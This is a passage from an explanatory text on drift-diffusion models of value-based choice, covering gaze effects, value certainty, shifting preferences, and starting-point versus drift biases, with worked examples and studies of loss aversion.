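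A higher drift rate makes choices both faster and more accurate. People might instead lower their thresholds because they relax when either option would be fine, but this would explain only the speed. With a drift rate of 0.5, for example, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0.7 cuts the mean decision time from 0.92 to 0.47 seconds but also cuts accuracy from 73% to 67%.

There is also direct evidence that people don't relax when choosing between good options. In some blocks of trials, Shevlin and colleagues told participants beforehand whether the coming options would be of low, middle or high value. This warning slowed high-value choices relative to middle-value ones, whereas it should have made them even faster if people cared less about such choices. The fitted thresholds also rose, clearly for snacks and images and less certainly for colours, apparently because people thought the better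 options deserved more care.

When there was no warning, the fitted thresholds were lower for high-value pairs, which seems to fit the relaxation story after all. But people could not have lowered their thresholds in advance for a pair whose value they didn't yet know. Shevlin and colleagues suspect the result is an artefact of leaving gaze out of the model. Fitting a standard model to choices simulated with constant thresholds and an attentional effect that multiplies value makes the thresholds appear to fall as overall value rises.

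The attentional model needs no extra assumption to explain why choices between high-value options are fast. Because the gaze term grows with the sum of the values, a snack rated 9 moves the decision variable strongly towards its threshold whenever the person looks at it. In the extreme case where she looks at only one of the two snacks, picked at random, the parameters fitted by Krajbich and colleagues give a mean decision time of 2.2 seconds for snacks rated 2 and 1, and 0.8 seconds for snacks rated 9 and 8.

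However, this model wrongly predicts that accuracy falls as both values rise. In the same extreme case, she chooses the better snack on 62% of trials when the ratings are 2 and 1, but on only 50% when they are 9 and 8, because her choice then depends almost entirely on which snack she happened to look at. People normally look at both snacks, which reduces this loss of accuracy but doesn't reverse it. Gaze may therefore explain part of the speed, but the higher accuracy needs another explanation, such as the extra effort that Shevlin and colleagues propose.

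They also considered whether memory could explain the effect, since people may recall their favourite snacks more easily, but this would not explain the results for abstract images that participants had never seen before the experiment, or for colours arranged along a simple scale. In a further study with gambles, whose outcomes and probabilities appeared as numbers, high-value choices showed no such advantage, perhaps because larger numbers take longer to process.

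### Gaze before and after the decision

If gaze multiplies value, where people look should predict their choices more strongly when both options are good, as *A causal role for the right frontal eye fields in value comparison* explains. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) tested a version of this prediction in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*. In simulations of Krajbich's attentional model, the tendency to choose the snack looked at last became stronger as overall value rose. In four sets of food-choice data, including the original one from 2010, this tendency stayed the same or became weaker.

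They also tested a less obvious prediction of the attentional model. If a person chooses the orange although she rated the chocolate bar higher, then according to the model, she probably did so because she looked at the orange for a long time. Choosing the chocolate bar requires no such explanation. The chosen snack should therefore have a larger advantage in looking time when the choice contradicts the ratings. The team found no reliable difference in any of seven data sets.

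They proposed a simple alternative in which gaze does not influence the decision. The decision variable reaches a threshold, the person's eyes move to the chosen snack about a third of a second later, and she usually presses the key after that. The last look matches the choice because the choice came first. The model also correctly predicts that people's gaze keeps moving towards the chosen snack just after the key press.

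Without a gaze effect, the new model needs another explanation for the speed of high-value choices. It assumes that the noise increases with overall value:

σ² = 1 + γ(uA + uB)

The constant γ sets how quickly the noise grows. More noise makes the decision variable reach a threshold sooner, but again lowers accuracy. With a drift rate of 0.5 and a threshold of 1, doubling the noise variance from 1 to 2 shortens the mean decision time from 0.92 to 0.49 seconds and lowers accuracy from 73% to 62%. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen acknowledge that this conflicts with the finding that people choose more accurately between good options, and suggest that extra effort may make up for the extra noise.

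Eye movements after the decision also can't explain everything about gaze. Total looking time predicts choice more strongly in the data than in the new model. When people looked at each snack only once, a longer first look made them more likely to choose the snack they had seen first, which the model can't explain. The team then combined the two accounts, so that gaze both influenced the decision and followed it. The combined model did better on the last look, but it still wrongly predicted a larger gaze advantage for choices that went against the ratings.

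The team tried adding random errors to the values to account for inaccurate ratings, but this did not solve the problem. If ratings are inaccurate, some choices that seem to contradict them may agree with what the person really wants.

Experiments that control where people look test this more directly. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen cite a meta-analysis in which such manipulations typically moved choices by only 2 to 4 percentage points from an even split. So looking at an option does seem to make people more likely to choose it, but by much less than if they ignored 70% of the other option's value, as a θ of 0.3 implies. Brain imaging also supports some influence during the decision, since *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* reports that gaze amplifies signals of accumulated value. The original model most likely treated many looks that came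 after the decision as causes of it.

### How sure people are of a value

The linear rule treats a rating of 5 for a familiar chocolate bar the same as a rating of 5 for an unfamiliar one, even though people can be much surer of the first rating. Lee and Usher (2021), in *Value Certainty in Drift-Diffusion Models of Preferential Choice*, pooled four experiments in which 191 people rated foods, said how certain they were of each rating, and then chose between pairs. People chose faster and more consistently when they were more certain about the two foods, and also when they were surer of the higher-rated food than of the lower-rated one.

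Uncertainty could enter the model in several places. In the formulas below, sA and sB are the uncertainties about the two values, and γ sets how strongly they matter.

| What uncertainty changes | Formula | Predicted effect of more uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | σ² + γ(sA² + sB²) replaces σ² | Faster, less consistent choices |
| Threshold | b[1 + γ(sA² + sB²)] replaces b | Slower, more consistent choices |
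| Noise and threshold | The noise grows as above, and the threshold grows in proportion to it | Slower, less consistent choices |
| Drift, for the pair | v = k(uA − uB) / √(sA² + sB²) | Slower, less consistent choices |
| Drift, for each option | v = k(uA/sA − uB/sB) | Depends on which option is uncertain |

The most obvious way to model an uncertain value is to add noise, since uncertainty should make the evidence more scattered. But this wrongly predicts that people decide fastest when they know least about what they want, because noise speeds up decisions. Raising the threshold corrects the response times but wrongly predicts that uncertain people choose more consistently.

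Changing the noise and threshold together, or dividing the drift rate by the uncertainty of the pair, predicts the right direction of effect for both measures. However, both versions treat the two options alike, so they can't explain why it matters which food the person is sure about.

The last version divides each value by its own uncertainty before comparing them. Suppose the chocolate bar is worth 5, the orange 4, k is 1 and both uncertainties are 1. The drift rate is then 1. If the uncertainty about the orange doubles, the drift rate rises to 5 − 2 = 3, and the person chooses the chocolate bar quickly and almost always. If the uncertainty about the chocolate bar doubles instead, the drift rate becomes 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, and she will usually choose the orange, although she rated it lower.

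Lee and Usher estimated that this version best described about 52% of people, compared with 26% for the standard model without certainty. Although it was not designed to do so, it also reproduced the faster choices between highly rated foods, probably because ratings of value and certainty were correlated in the data.

The evidence for this exact formula is weaker than the evidence that certainty matters. Most participants made fewer than 100 choices each, so Lee and Usher fitted the model to choices and mean response times rather than full response-time distributions. When they simulated data from each version using the participants' real ratings, their procedure identified the correct version only about half the time, compared with one time in six for guessing.

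Like the attentional model, the formula depends on where zero is. It makes uncertainty reduce the appeal of a good option but increase the appeal of a bad one, since −4 divided by 2 is −2. People who dislike risk would probably not find a bad option more attractive because it is uncertain.

### Values that change from one choice to the next

So far, each option has had one value, even if the person was unsure of it. But in the 2024 study by Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, people's preferences seemed to shift during a session of about an hour. To measure how far, the team started with each person's bids and went through that person's choices in order. After each choice, they added a fixed amount δ (delta) to the value of the chosen snack and subtracted the same amount from the value of the rejected one.

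The value of δ that best explained later choices averaged 18 cents, on a scale from $0 to $3. That is enough to reverse a close preference. If our chooser bids $2.00 for the chocolate bar and $1.80 for the orange but takes the orange, the procedure raises the orange's value to $1.98 and lowers the chocolate bar's to $1.82. The next time the two appear together, the orange's value is 16 cents higher.

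These updated values predicted choices much better than the bids did, and the bids added nothing once both were in the same analysis. The updated values also explained response times better, even though the team had calculated them from choices alone. Some decisions that looked difficult based on the bids turned out to be easy, and people had made them quickly. The same procedure improved predictions in food-choice data from two other groups, of 28 and 31 people.

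The procedure fitted worse when run from the last choice back to the first, so the values must have changed during the session. If each person's values had been fixed and her bids had misreported them, each choice would simply have revealed a little more about those values, and the order of the choices wouldn't have mattered.

Choosing the orange didn't necessarily make her like it more. She may have become thirsty, taken the orange for that reason, and still been thirsty a few trials later. To test whether such a lasting state of mind could explain the pattern, the team built a drift-diffusion model in which successive samples of evidence about a snack are correlated, and the last sample from one trial carries over to the next trial with the same snack. The fitted correlation between samples one second apart was about 0.11. The model's simulated choices showed the same pattern as the real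 ones, including the worse fit in reverse, even though choosing a snack didn't change its value in the model.

On this view, the person works out what a snack is worth while she decides, instead of looking up a stored value. Milosavljevic et al. and Krajbich et al. made a similar suggestion in 2010, that the brain picks out features of a food one at a time, recalls how good each one is, and adds up the results. The features that come to mind depend on the other snack and on the person's current state, so the drift rate for the same pair can be different ten minutes later.

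### What a fitted drift rate measures

A fitted drift rate measures how fast evidence accumulated in favour of one option, relative to the noise, averaged over the fitted trials. It is useful because it separates weak evidence from caution and rises roughly in proportion to the value difference.

In the attentional model, the drift rate also depends on gaze, so it doesn't directly measure how much more a person wants one option than the other. For the snacks rated 5 and 4, the average drift rate is 0.21 if the person divides her gaze equally, 0.50 if she spends 65% of the time looking at the chocolate bar, and about zero if she spends 40% of the time looking at it. A modeller who leaves gaze out would report three different strengths of preference, even though her ratings are the same in all three cases.

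Recording gaze solves this problem only if the model's drift rate changes with gaze from moment to moment. Averaging the drift rate over the trial allows the use of formulas for a constant drift rate, but *Time-Averaged Drift Approximations are Inconsistent for Inference in Drift Diffusion Models* (2025) rejects this method because its estimates do not converge on the true values, however many trials there are. The average leaves out the order of the looks, which matters as well as their total length. For example, an early look at the chocolate bar can end the decision before the person has paid much attention to the orange.

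The estimate of the slope k also depends on how accurately the researcher has measured the values. Suppose the errors in the measured value differences have the same variance as the true differences, and both follow normal distributions. The fitted slope will then be about half the true one, because on average half of a large measured difference is error. The model can still fit well, because across-trial variability in the drift rate absorbs the errors.

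This makes comparisons between groups risky. If one group has a lower slope than another, its members may respond less strongly to value, or they may have rated the foods carelessly, felt less sure of their ratings, or changed their minds more often during the session. Researchers can test some of these possibilities by asking for ratings twice, recording certainty, or repeating pairs at different intervals. They can also avoid ratings and set the values directly, as Shevlin and colleagues did with their coloured squares, although the experiment is then no longer about what people like.

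## What a biased starting point does to choices and response times

Most people refuse a coin toss that would win them $11 or lose them $10, even though they would gain money on average. The usual explanation is that losses weigh more than gains, which makes the drift rate point towards refusing. Zhao, Walasek and Bhatia, in *Psychological mechanisms of loss aversion*, consider the further possibility that people lean towards refusing before they have read the amounts. A theory that derives choices from values alone can't explain this lean, because the person doesn't know the values yet. A drift-diffusion model can represent it as a starting point x0 nearer the threshold for refusing.

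### Formulas for any starting point

For a start at any x0 between −b and +b, the choice probability and the mean decision time are:

P(A) = [1 − exp(−2v(b + x0)/σ²)] / [1 − exp(−4vb/σ²)]

Mean decision time = [b(2P(A) − 1) − x0] / v

Wang and Zaman prove both formulas, with the lower threshold at zero instead of −b. The first formula follows from the quantity exp(−2vx/σ²), whose average stays constant during a decision because the drift and the noise change that average by equal and opposite amounts. The quantity starts at exp(−2vx0/σ²) and ends at exp(−2vb/σ²) if the person chooses A or at exp(2vb/σ²) if she chooses B. The average of the two end values, weighted by P(A) and 1 − P(A), must therefore equal the starting value, which determines P(A). The second formula follows as it did for a neutral start, except that x now begins at x0.

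When the drift rate is zero, the probability of choosing the option favored by the starting point is (b + x0)/2b, and the mean decision time is (b² − x0²)/σ². If b and σ are both 1 and two snacks are equally valued, a starting point of x0 = 0.3 raises the favored snack's share of choices from 50% to 65% but shortens the mean decision time only from 1 second to 0.91 seconds.

The mean time also differs between the two choices. Srivastava and colleagues derive it for each one separately:

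Mean time when choosing A = (2b/v) coth(2vb/σ²) − ((b + x0)/v) coth(v(b + x0)/σ²)

Here coth is 1 divided by tanh. Replacing x0 with −x0 gives the mean time when choosing B. At zero drift, the mean time when choosing A is [4b² − (b + x0)²]/3σ². In the example of two equally valued snacks, choosing the favoured one takes 0.77 seconds on average, and choosing the other takes 1.17 seconds.

### A head start compared with a drift bias

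Suppose someone values the chocolate bar more than the orange, so that the drift rate is 0.5 towards the chocolate, with b and σ still at 1. Either a head start of 0.3 or a drift bias that raises the drift rate to about 0.83 could make her choose chocolate more often.

| | Choices of chocolate | Mean time, chocolate | Mean time, orange | Mean time, all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias (x0 = 0, v = 0.5) | 73% | 0.92 s | 0.92 s | 0.92 s |
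| Starting-point bias (x0 = 0.3, v = 0.5) | 84% | 0.70 s | 1.09 s | 0.77 s |
| Drift bias (x0 = 0, v = 0.83) | 84% | 0.82 s | 0.82 s | 0.82 s |

The two biases have the same effect on her choices. But the starting-point bias makes her choose chocolate faster and the orange more slowly, while the drift bias speeds up both choices equally.

The drift bias also has exactly the same effect as a higher value for the chocolate bar. If a value difference of 20 cents produces a drift rate of 0.4, as in the first example, the bias is equivalent to about 17 extra cents. Her choices and response times on this pair can't distinguish the two, so we would need a separate measure of value, such as her bids, and a range of pairs. A starting-point bias is easier to distinguish from value because it makes one choice faster than the other, which a difference in value wouldn't do if she started from neutral.

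The fastest responses best distinguish a starting-point bias from a drift bias. Leite and Ratcliff (2011), in *What cognitive processes drive response biases?*, examine the "leading edge" of the response times, the time by which 10% of responses have been made. They explain that moving the starting point shifts the leading edge, whereas a small or moderate drift bias barely changes it. In the example, the leading edge for chocolate choices is 0.25 seconds of decision time without a bias, 0.14 with the starting-point bias and 0.23 with the drift bias.

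### Why the head start fades

The next table shows how often she chooses chocolate among decisions that end at a given time. The last row is for a head start towards the orange.

| Decision time | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 1 s | 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Starting-point bias, x0 = 0.3 | 97% | 83% | 75% | 73% |
| Drift bias, v = 0.83 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Starting-point bias, x0 = −0.3 | 20% | 60% | 71% | 73% |

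A decision can end within 0.2 seconds only if noise carries x quickly to a threshold, which is much more likely over a distance of 0.7 than over 1.3. After a second or two, most decisions that began near the chocolate threshold have already ended there. In those that remain, x has wandered between the thresholds for so long that its current level is almost independent of where it began. The odds of choosing chocolate therefore return to those of a neutral start.

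The speed of this return depends on the threshold and the noise. For a neutral start, the odds of A over B are exp(2vb/σ²) at every decision time. A starting-point bias multiplies them by a factor that, except in fast decisions, is close to

(1 + q)/(1 − q), with q = 4 sin(πx0/2b) exp(−3π²σ²t/8b²)

The angle in the sine is in radians. In the example, this approximation is accurate to within 1% from half a second onwards, and q halves about every 0.19 seconds. Doubling the threshold would make each halving take four times as long, because noise takes four times as long to cover twice the distance.

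A drift bias of 0.33 multiplies the odds by about 1.95 at every decision time. The bias adds more to x the longer the decision lasts, but by the mirror-image argument the odds depend only on where x ends.

Urai, de Gee and colleagues (2019), in *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation*, use this difference as a test. They sort each person's responses into five groups from fastest to slowest and calculate how often the responses in each group follow the bias. This "conditional bias function" falls with response time if the starting point causes the bias, whereas a bias caused by drift remains even in the slowest group.

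### When the bias favours the worse option

A head start of 0.3 towards the orange lowers choices of chocolate from 73% to 58%. She now takes 0.70 seconds on average to choose the orange and 1.09 to choose chocolate, so her errors are faster than her correct choices. These are the same two times as before, with the snacks swapped, because the formula for each choice's average time gives the same result when v changes sign. She therefore takes an average of 0.70 seconds to choose the snack with the head start, whether it is the better or the worse one.

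With a drift bias of 0.33 towards the orange, she would also choose chocolate on 58% of trials, but either choice would take 0.99 seconds.

Caution helps much more against a head start than against a drift bias. If she raises her threshold from 1 to 2, she chooses chocolate on 88% of trials without a bias and on 83% with the head start towards the orange, a reduction of 5 percentage points instead of 15. With the drift bias, she chooses chocolate on only 66% of trials, so the reduction grows from 15 points to 22. The head start matters less at the higher threshold because it is small compared with the evidence she requires, whereas the drift bias distorts the evidence itself.

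A person who refuses gambles because her starting point is biased toward refusing could correct much of the bias by taking longer to decide. If she refuses them because of a constant dislike of gambling, which acts as a drift bias, taking longer would make her refuse more consistently.

### The starting point as a prior belief

A head start can be useful when one option is more likely to be the better one. Suppose again that the drift rate is either +v or −v and that the person knows v. If both are equally likely, the odds that A is better are exp(2vx/σ²). If they aren't, she can include what she knew beforehand by starting at the level that corresponds to the prior odds:

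x0 = σ² ln(prior odds) / 2v

The prior odds are the probability that A is better divided by the probability that B is, before she sees any evidence. With this start, x always represents the current odds, including the prior. Bogacz and colleagues credit the rule to the psychologist Ward Edwards, who published it in 1965.

With v at 0.5 and σ at 1, a start of 0.3 corresponds to prior odds of 1.35 that A is better, or a 57% chance. If A is better on 57% of trials, the chooser is right on 84% of those trials and 58% of the others, or 73% overall. This is exactly her accuracy with a neutral start, but her mean decision time falls from 0.92 seconds to 0.83.

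Another psychologist, Stephen Link, proposed a rival rule in 1975 that minimizes errors for a given threshold. It sets the starting point only half as far from neutral as Edwards's rule does. In the example, a start of 0.15 raises accuracy to 73.6% but takes 0.90 seconds. Bogacz and colleagues compared the two rules with starting points estimated from three perceptual experiments. Edwards's rule came closer in all three, though the difference was statistically significant in only one.

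If the prior is strong enough, x0 reaches the threshold. In the example, this happens at a prior of 73%, because she is 73% sure of A when x reaches +1. Bogacz and colleagues show that someone who wants as much reward as possible per unit of time should then choose the more likely option without waiting for evidence. x0 is more likely to reach the threshold when the evidence is weak, because the rule divides by v.

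For choices about value, the rule implies that people should start nearer the option that has usually turned out better. Zhao and colleagues interpret the bias against gambles partly in this way, since a person who expects most gambles to be bad has reason to start nearer refusal. But we can't tell from a fitted x0 alone whether expectation or habit produced it, or how strong a belief is. A start of 0.3 corresponds to a 57% prior when v is 0.5 and 65% when v is 1.

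### When difficulty varies between trials

The rule requires the person to know the drift rate v, which depends on the value difference and so usually changes from one pair to the next. With a 57% prior, the rule gives a starting point of 0.15 when v is 1, 0.3 when v is 0.5 and 0.6 when v is 0.25. She has to set her starting point before she knows which drift rate applies.

Hanks, Mazurek and colleagues (2011), in *Elapsed Decision Time Affects the Weighting of Prior Probability*, use balls drawn from an urn to explain the problem. Suppose one urn holds mostly red balls and another mostly white, in mirror-image proportions, and someone draws two red balls from one of them. If the mixtures are 90 to 10, the draws favour the mostly red urn by 81 to 1. If the mixtures are 55 to 45, they favour it by only about 1.5 to 1. The same two red balls should therefore outweigh a prior of 4 to 1 for the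 mostly white urn in the first case but not in the second.

As in the argument for falling thresholds, a decision still unresolved after several seconds is probably based on weak evidence. A given level of x is then a weaker sign of which option is better than it would have been early on, so the prior should get more weight relative to x.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate if drift rates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation η (eta), around +v when A is the correct answer and around −v when B is. After t seconds, the prior is then worth

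(σ² + η²t) ln(prior odds) / 2v

in units of x. The first part of this is the usual head start. The second grows steadily with time, just as a drift bias does. With σ at 1, v at 0.5, η at 0.5 and a 57% prior, the prior is worth 0.3 at the start and 0.6 after four seconds. No single offset is right at both times. This is also why Bogacz and colleagues conclude that the best response to a prior combines a starting-point bias with a drift bias when difficulty varies.

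Hanks and colleagues propose a more general formula, which uses the person's accuracy at each decision time when both answers are equally likely:

Bias at time t = b × ln(prior odds) / ln(odds that a decision ending at time t is correct)

If decisions that end early are 90% correct and those that end late are 70% correct, a 60% prior is equivalent to 18% of the threshold's height early on and 48% later. The formula is approximate because it assumes that the log odds increase linearly with x.

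van Ravenzwaaij, Mulder and colleagues (2012), in *Do the Dynamics of Prior Information Depend on Task Context?*, disagree about the best strategy. In their analysis, moving the starting point is optimal whether or not difficulty varies, and a drift bias isn't needed. The disagreement may partly be about what "optimal" means here. A start that gives the best results with constant thresholds need not represent the odds correctly at every moment, and constant thresholds are themselves not generally the best ones when difficulty varies. The argument from the urns still shows that a fixed offset misstates the prior at most times, but it doesn't show that this costs the person much.

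A drift bias therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a person has a distorted view of the evidence. Someone who uses prior knowledge well when difficulty varies may show a bias that persists in slow decisions, and a modeller could mistake that bias for a higher value of the favoured option.

### Patterns that resemble a starting-point bias

Unequal thresholds are mathematically equivalent to a starting-point bias. A person who starts at zero with thresholds at +0.7 and −1.3 behaves exactly like one who starts at 0.3 with thresholds at ±1, because only the distances from the start to the thresholds matter. She may lean towards chocolate beforehand, or she may require less evidence for chocolate than for the orange. A researcher can't tell which from her choices and response times, however many trials there are. Saying that someone "starts out" in favour of an option therefore depends on the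 convention that the thresholds are symmetric around zero.

A faster hand can make one choice quicker without affecting the decision. Suppose she presses the chocolate key with her better hand and saves 0.1 seconds each time. Chocolate responses are then 0.1 seconds faster than orange ones, but she still chooses chocolate 73% of the time. Chocolate's share is above 73% among the fastest responses and about 70% among the slow ones. A head start towards chocolate would raise its overall share, and the share would not fall below 73% even among slow responses.

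Swapping the keys during the experiment controls for one hand being consistently faster, but not for people preparing to respond with a particular hand. In *What mechanisms mediate prior probability effects on rapid-choice decision-making?*, Puri, Hinder and Heathcote (2023) told people before each trial that a response with one particular hand was 70% likely. They note that this kind of warning may change the time needed to produce the response as well as the amount of evidence required. If a model uses a single non-decision time for both responses, some of the effect of this preparation could be mistaken for a shift in the starting point.

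Easier trials on one side can also produce the pattern. Suppose that in half the trials the chocolate is much better than the fruit, with a drift rate of 1.5 towards chocolate, and in the other half the fruit is slightly better, with a drift rate of 0.5 towards fruit. A person with a neutral starting point chooses chocolate 61% of the time, taking 0.67 seconds on average for chocolate and 0.90 for fruit. Chocolate's share also falls with decision time, from 70% at 0.2 seconds to 42% at 2 seconds. Most chocolate choices come from the easy pairs, which makes the averages look like those of someone with a starting point biased towards chocolate.

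The solution is to compare response times for the two choices within the same pair, or among pairs with the same value difference. Zhao and colleagues accordingly predict that, without a starting-point bias, accepting a given gamble should take as long as refusing it. Wang and Zaman compared the response times for choosing each item in every pair in their polls and found no significant difference, in either the 33 pairs judged by students or the 60 judged by online workers. But they pooled different people's answers, so individual biases in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

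Even within a pair, a drift rate that varies from trial to trial makes errors slower than correct choices, which looks like a head start for the better snack. Pairs in which the supposedly favoured snack is the worse one can distinguish the two explanations. If the chooser has a head start towards chocolate, she will still choose it faster than the alternative in these pairs, whereas variable drift alone would make her choose it more slowly.

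## Experiments that separate a biased start from biased evaluation

At least three biases could explain why most people refuse a coin toss with $11 to win and $10 to lose. Zhao and colleagues put all three into one model, in which +b is the threshold for accepting a gamble and −b the threshold for refusing it. The drift rate is

v = βG × gain − βL × loss + α

Here βG and βL are the weights a person gives to gains and losses, and α is a constant drift bias.

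| Bias towards refusing | In the model | Time to refuse or accept the same gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on losses | βL greater than βG | Equal |
| Drift bias | α below zero | Equal |
| Starting-point bias | x0 below zero | Refusing is faster |

Extra weight on losses is the explanation given by prospect theory, the leading psychological theory of choice under risk. If losses weigh 1.5 times as much as gains, a possible loss of $10 cancels out a possible gain of $15. A negative α instead makes every gamble less attractive by the same amount, whatever the stakes. A starting-point bias might reflect a preference for leaving things as they are.

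### Two hundred gambles

In their first experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked 49 people to accept or refuse 200 gambles, each with an even chance of winning or losing some amount between $1 and $10. Everyone began with $10, and at the end one gamble picked at random counted for real money. The keys for accepting and refusing swapped between blocks, so the results could not be explained by one hand being faster than the other.

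The gambles were fair on average, but people refused 71.5% of them. They typically accepted only if the gain was more than 1.75 times the loss. Refusals took 1.30 seconds on average and acceptances 1.72 seconds.

Either a starting-point bias or easier trials on one side could produce this gap. Someone who weights losses heavily will quickly refuse the many gambles that look terrible to her, but will accept others more slowly because most of them are close calls.

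To remove the effect of these easier trials, the team ran a regression for each person that predicted the logarithm of the response time from the gain and the loss. They then sorted the trials into five groups by the part of the response time that the regression did not explain. Refusals were still most common in the fastest group and least common in the slowest.

This correction is only approximate, because a linear regression assumes that response times rise or fall steadily with the amounts, whereas people are usually slowest near indifference. The team therefore also simulated choices from the fitted models, in which choices near indifference are automatically slow. The model could reproduce the decline in refusals from fast to slow trials without either of the other two biases, but not without a starting-point bias.

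They then compared the models using the deviance information criterion (DIC), which measures how poorly a model fits the data and adds a penalty for flexibility, so lower scores are better. The full model scored 17,184. Fixing the starting point at neutral raised the score by 957 points, giving gains and losses equal weight raised it by 364, and removing the constant raised it by 188. On a closely related scale, the Akaike information criterion (AIC), differences of about 10 already count as clear, so the data support including all three biases. The constant mattered even though it averaged about zero, because it was positive for about half the people and negative for the rest.

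The model's estimates suggest that the extra weight on losses accounts for more of the refusals than the starting point does. The group's average starting point was 21% of the way from neutral to the threshold for refusing, and losses weighed about 1.5 times as much as gains. With these estimates, the formula for a biased start gives a refusal rate of about 72%, almost exactly the observed figure. Moving the starting point to neutral lowers the rate to 65%, while giving losses the same weight as gains lowers it to 60%. The starting point still improves the fit scores more because it also explains the response times.

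The starting point also explains differences between people better than loss weighting does. People's acceptance rates correlated at 0.88 with their fitted starting points, but had no clear relation to their relative weighting of losses. Researchers often treat a high refusal rate as a sign that someone weights losses heavily, but in this experiment that would have been a poor guide. However, the correlation doesn't independently confirm the model, because the starting points were estimated from the same choices.

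Other work places loss aversion in the drift rate. The review *Neural Substrates of the Drift-Diffusion Model in Brain Disorders* describes a 2017 study by Clay and colleagues, which found that more loss-averse people had lower drift rates and linked these rates to where they looked. This is compatible with the results of Zhao and colleagues, who also found that losses had extra weight in the drift rate.

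### Changing what people expect

If the lean towards refusing reflects an expectation that gambles are usually bad, facing mostly good gambles should weaken it. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave 52 people mostly attractive gambles, with gains of $6 to $15 and losses of $1 to $10. Another 49 people faced mostly unattractive gambles, with gains of $1 to $10 and losses of $6 to $15. The first group refused 51% of its gambles and the second refused 89%. The average starting point was 7% of the way to the threshold for refusing in the first group and 32% in the second.

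The two groups saw different sets of gambles, so we can learn little about the cause from their overall refusal rates. But both sets included the same 25 gambles, with gains and losses between $6 and $10. These were the worst gambles the high-payoff group saw and the best for the low-payoff group.

| On the shared gambles | High-payoff group | Low-payoff group |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptances | 13% | 35% |
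| Extra time to accept rather than refuse | 0.19 s | 0.88 s |
| Average fitted drift rate | −1.06 | −0.20 |

The high-payoff group accepted fewer of these gambles, but was not much slower to accept than to refuse. A difference in starting point alone can't explain this, because the group with the stronger initial bias towards refusing should refuse more often and show a larger gap between its acceptance and refusal times. The fitted model explains the pattern by giving the high-payoff group a weaker initial bias towards refusing but a harsher evaluation of these gambles.

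The results for the shared gambles also answer an objection to the first experiment. Acceptances may have been slow there because they were the rarer response. A drift rate that varies between trials makes the rarer response slow even from a neutral start, and Zhao and colleagues' model had no across-trial variability. But this would have made the response-time gap on the shared gambles larger in the high-payoff group, where acceptances were rarest and the average drift was furthest from zero, and the gap was much smaller in that group.

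The change in payoffs affected the weight on losses as well as the starting point. Losses weighed 2.11 times as much as gains in the high-payoff group and 1.03 times as much in the low-payoff group, apparently because people judge a gamble by comparison with the others they have seen. The relative importance of the two biases also changed. In the high-payoff group, removing the extra weight on losses from the model worsened the DIC by 1,071 points, and removing the starting-point bias worsened it by 769. In the low-payoff group, the figures were 186 and 914. How much of loss aversion comes from the starting point therefore depends on the payoffs.

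Experience in the laboratory can't be the only source of the bias towards refusing. The high-payoff group still had a slight bias towards refusing, despite seeing mostly good gambles, and the same relation between choices and response times was already present in people's first 25 decisions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people bring the bias from everyday life.

They also use it to explain an older finding. People show less loss aversion when they choose between a gamble and a sure $0 than when they accept or refuse the gamble, even though the possible outcomes are the same. Refusing is a natural default because it leaves things as they are, but when two options are listed, neither is an obvious default.

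### How a predisposition forms and fades

Desai and Krajbich (2020), in *Decomposing categorical and item-specific preferences using sequential sampling models*, began by asking how to get people to choose a salad over a burger. Someone might choose the salad more often because salads have usually been better, because it comes with a discount, or because the portion is larger. All three would raise the salad's share of choices but should affect the model differently.

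In two experiments, with 67 and 89 people, participants rated snack foods and then chose between pairs of them. The researchers picked one side of the screen as the target side and made it more attractive in different ways:

| Condition | What changed | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion | The target side had the better food on most trials | Starting point |
| Quarter | The target side came with a 25-cent bonus | Drift, by a constant amount |
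| Double | The target side had twice as much food | Drift, in proportion to the food's value |
| Demand | Participants heard that the study tested whether people favour the target side | No overall starting-point bias |

The Demand condition matters because participants may try to do what they think a researcher wants. Telling people about a possible preference for one side did not move their starting point toward it, so the bias in the Proportion condition probably came from experience with the foods.

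Desai and Krajbich also tracked the starting point during the experiment. It moved further towards the target side in conditions where that side was consistently better, and back towards neutral in conditions where the two sides were equally attractive. This pattern fits a learned expectation rather than a fixed habit of preferring one side, which would not fade in this way.

*Social and non-social feedback stimuli lead to comparable levels of reward learning* reports similar growth in a task where one of two responses earned rewards more often. Over three blocks of trials, the average starting point was 6% of the way from neutral to the threshold for the more rewarding response. It moved closer to that threshold in each successive block, even though people could have judged each stimulus as it came.

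### Changing proportions or the cutoff

Perceptual experiments can separate the two biases more cleanly, because the experimenter decides what counts as evidence for each answer. Leite and Ratcliff showed 18 people grids that could hold up to 100 asterisks. On each trial, people judged whether the number of asterisks was low or high relative to a cutoff, which was 50 in the basic version.

In one condition, the cutoff stayed at 50 but one kind of grid appeared more often than the other, which moved the fitted starting point towards the more frequent answer. In another, low and high grids were equally common but the cutoff changed, for example to 40 or 60, and this changed the fitted drift rates rather than the starting point.

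The second result makes sense because the cutoff determines which answer a grid supports. A grid with 45 asterisks is evidence for "low" when the cutoff is 50 and for "high" when it is 40, however long a person looks at it. A higher proportion of high grids gives the person a reason to expect "high" but doesn't change which answer 45 asterisks support.

A customer can have either kind of bias. If she decides to spend less this month, the same $6 lunch now counts against buying, which is a change in drift. If the last few cafés were overpriced, she may already lean towards not buying when she opens the menu, which is a change in starting point.

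Leite and Ratcliff also gave more points for one answer than for the other. This moved the starting point, but by less than changing the proportions did. *The diffusion model visualizer* lists further experiments of both kinds, including one on recognition memory in which the starting point shifted with the proportion of old and new items in the test.

### Products that nobody could choose

Other items shown alongside two options can also bias the choice between them. Izakson, Yoo and colleagues (2024), in *Valuations of target items are drawn towards unavailable decoy items*, first asked people how much they would pay for consumer products. In the main task, 24 of these people saw three products on each side of a screen for four seconds. The researchers then highlighted one product on each side, and participants had 1.5 seconds to choose between those two, with the other four no longer available.

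People chose the better of the two highlighted products more often when the unavailable products next to it were valuable, and less often when they were poor, although they should have ignored the unavailable products. The effect was clearest in the fastest fifth of choices, weaker in the next fifth, and absent in the slowest. A starting point biased towards the side with the better set would produce this pattern.

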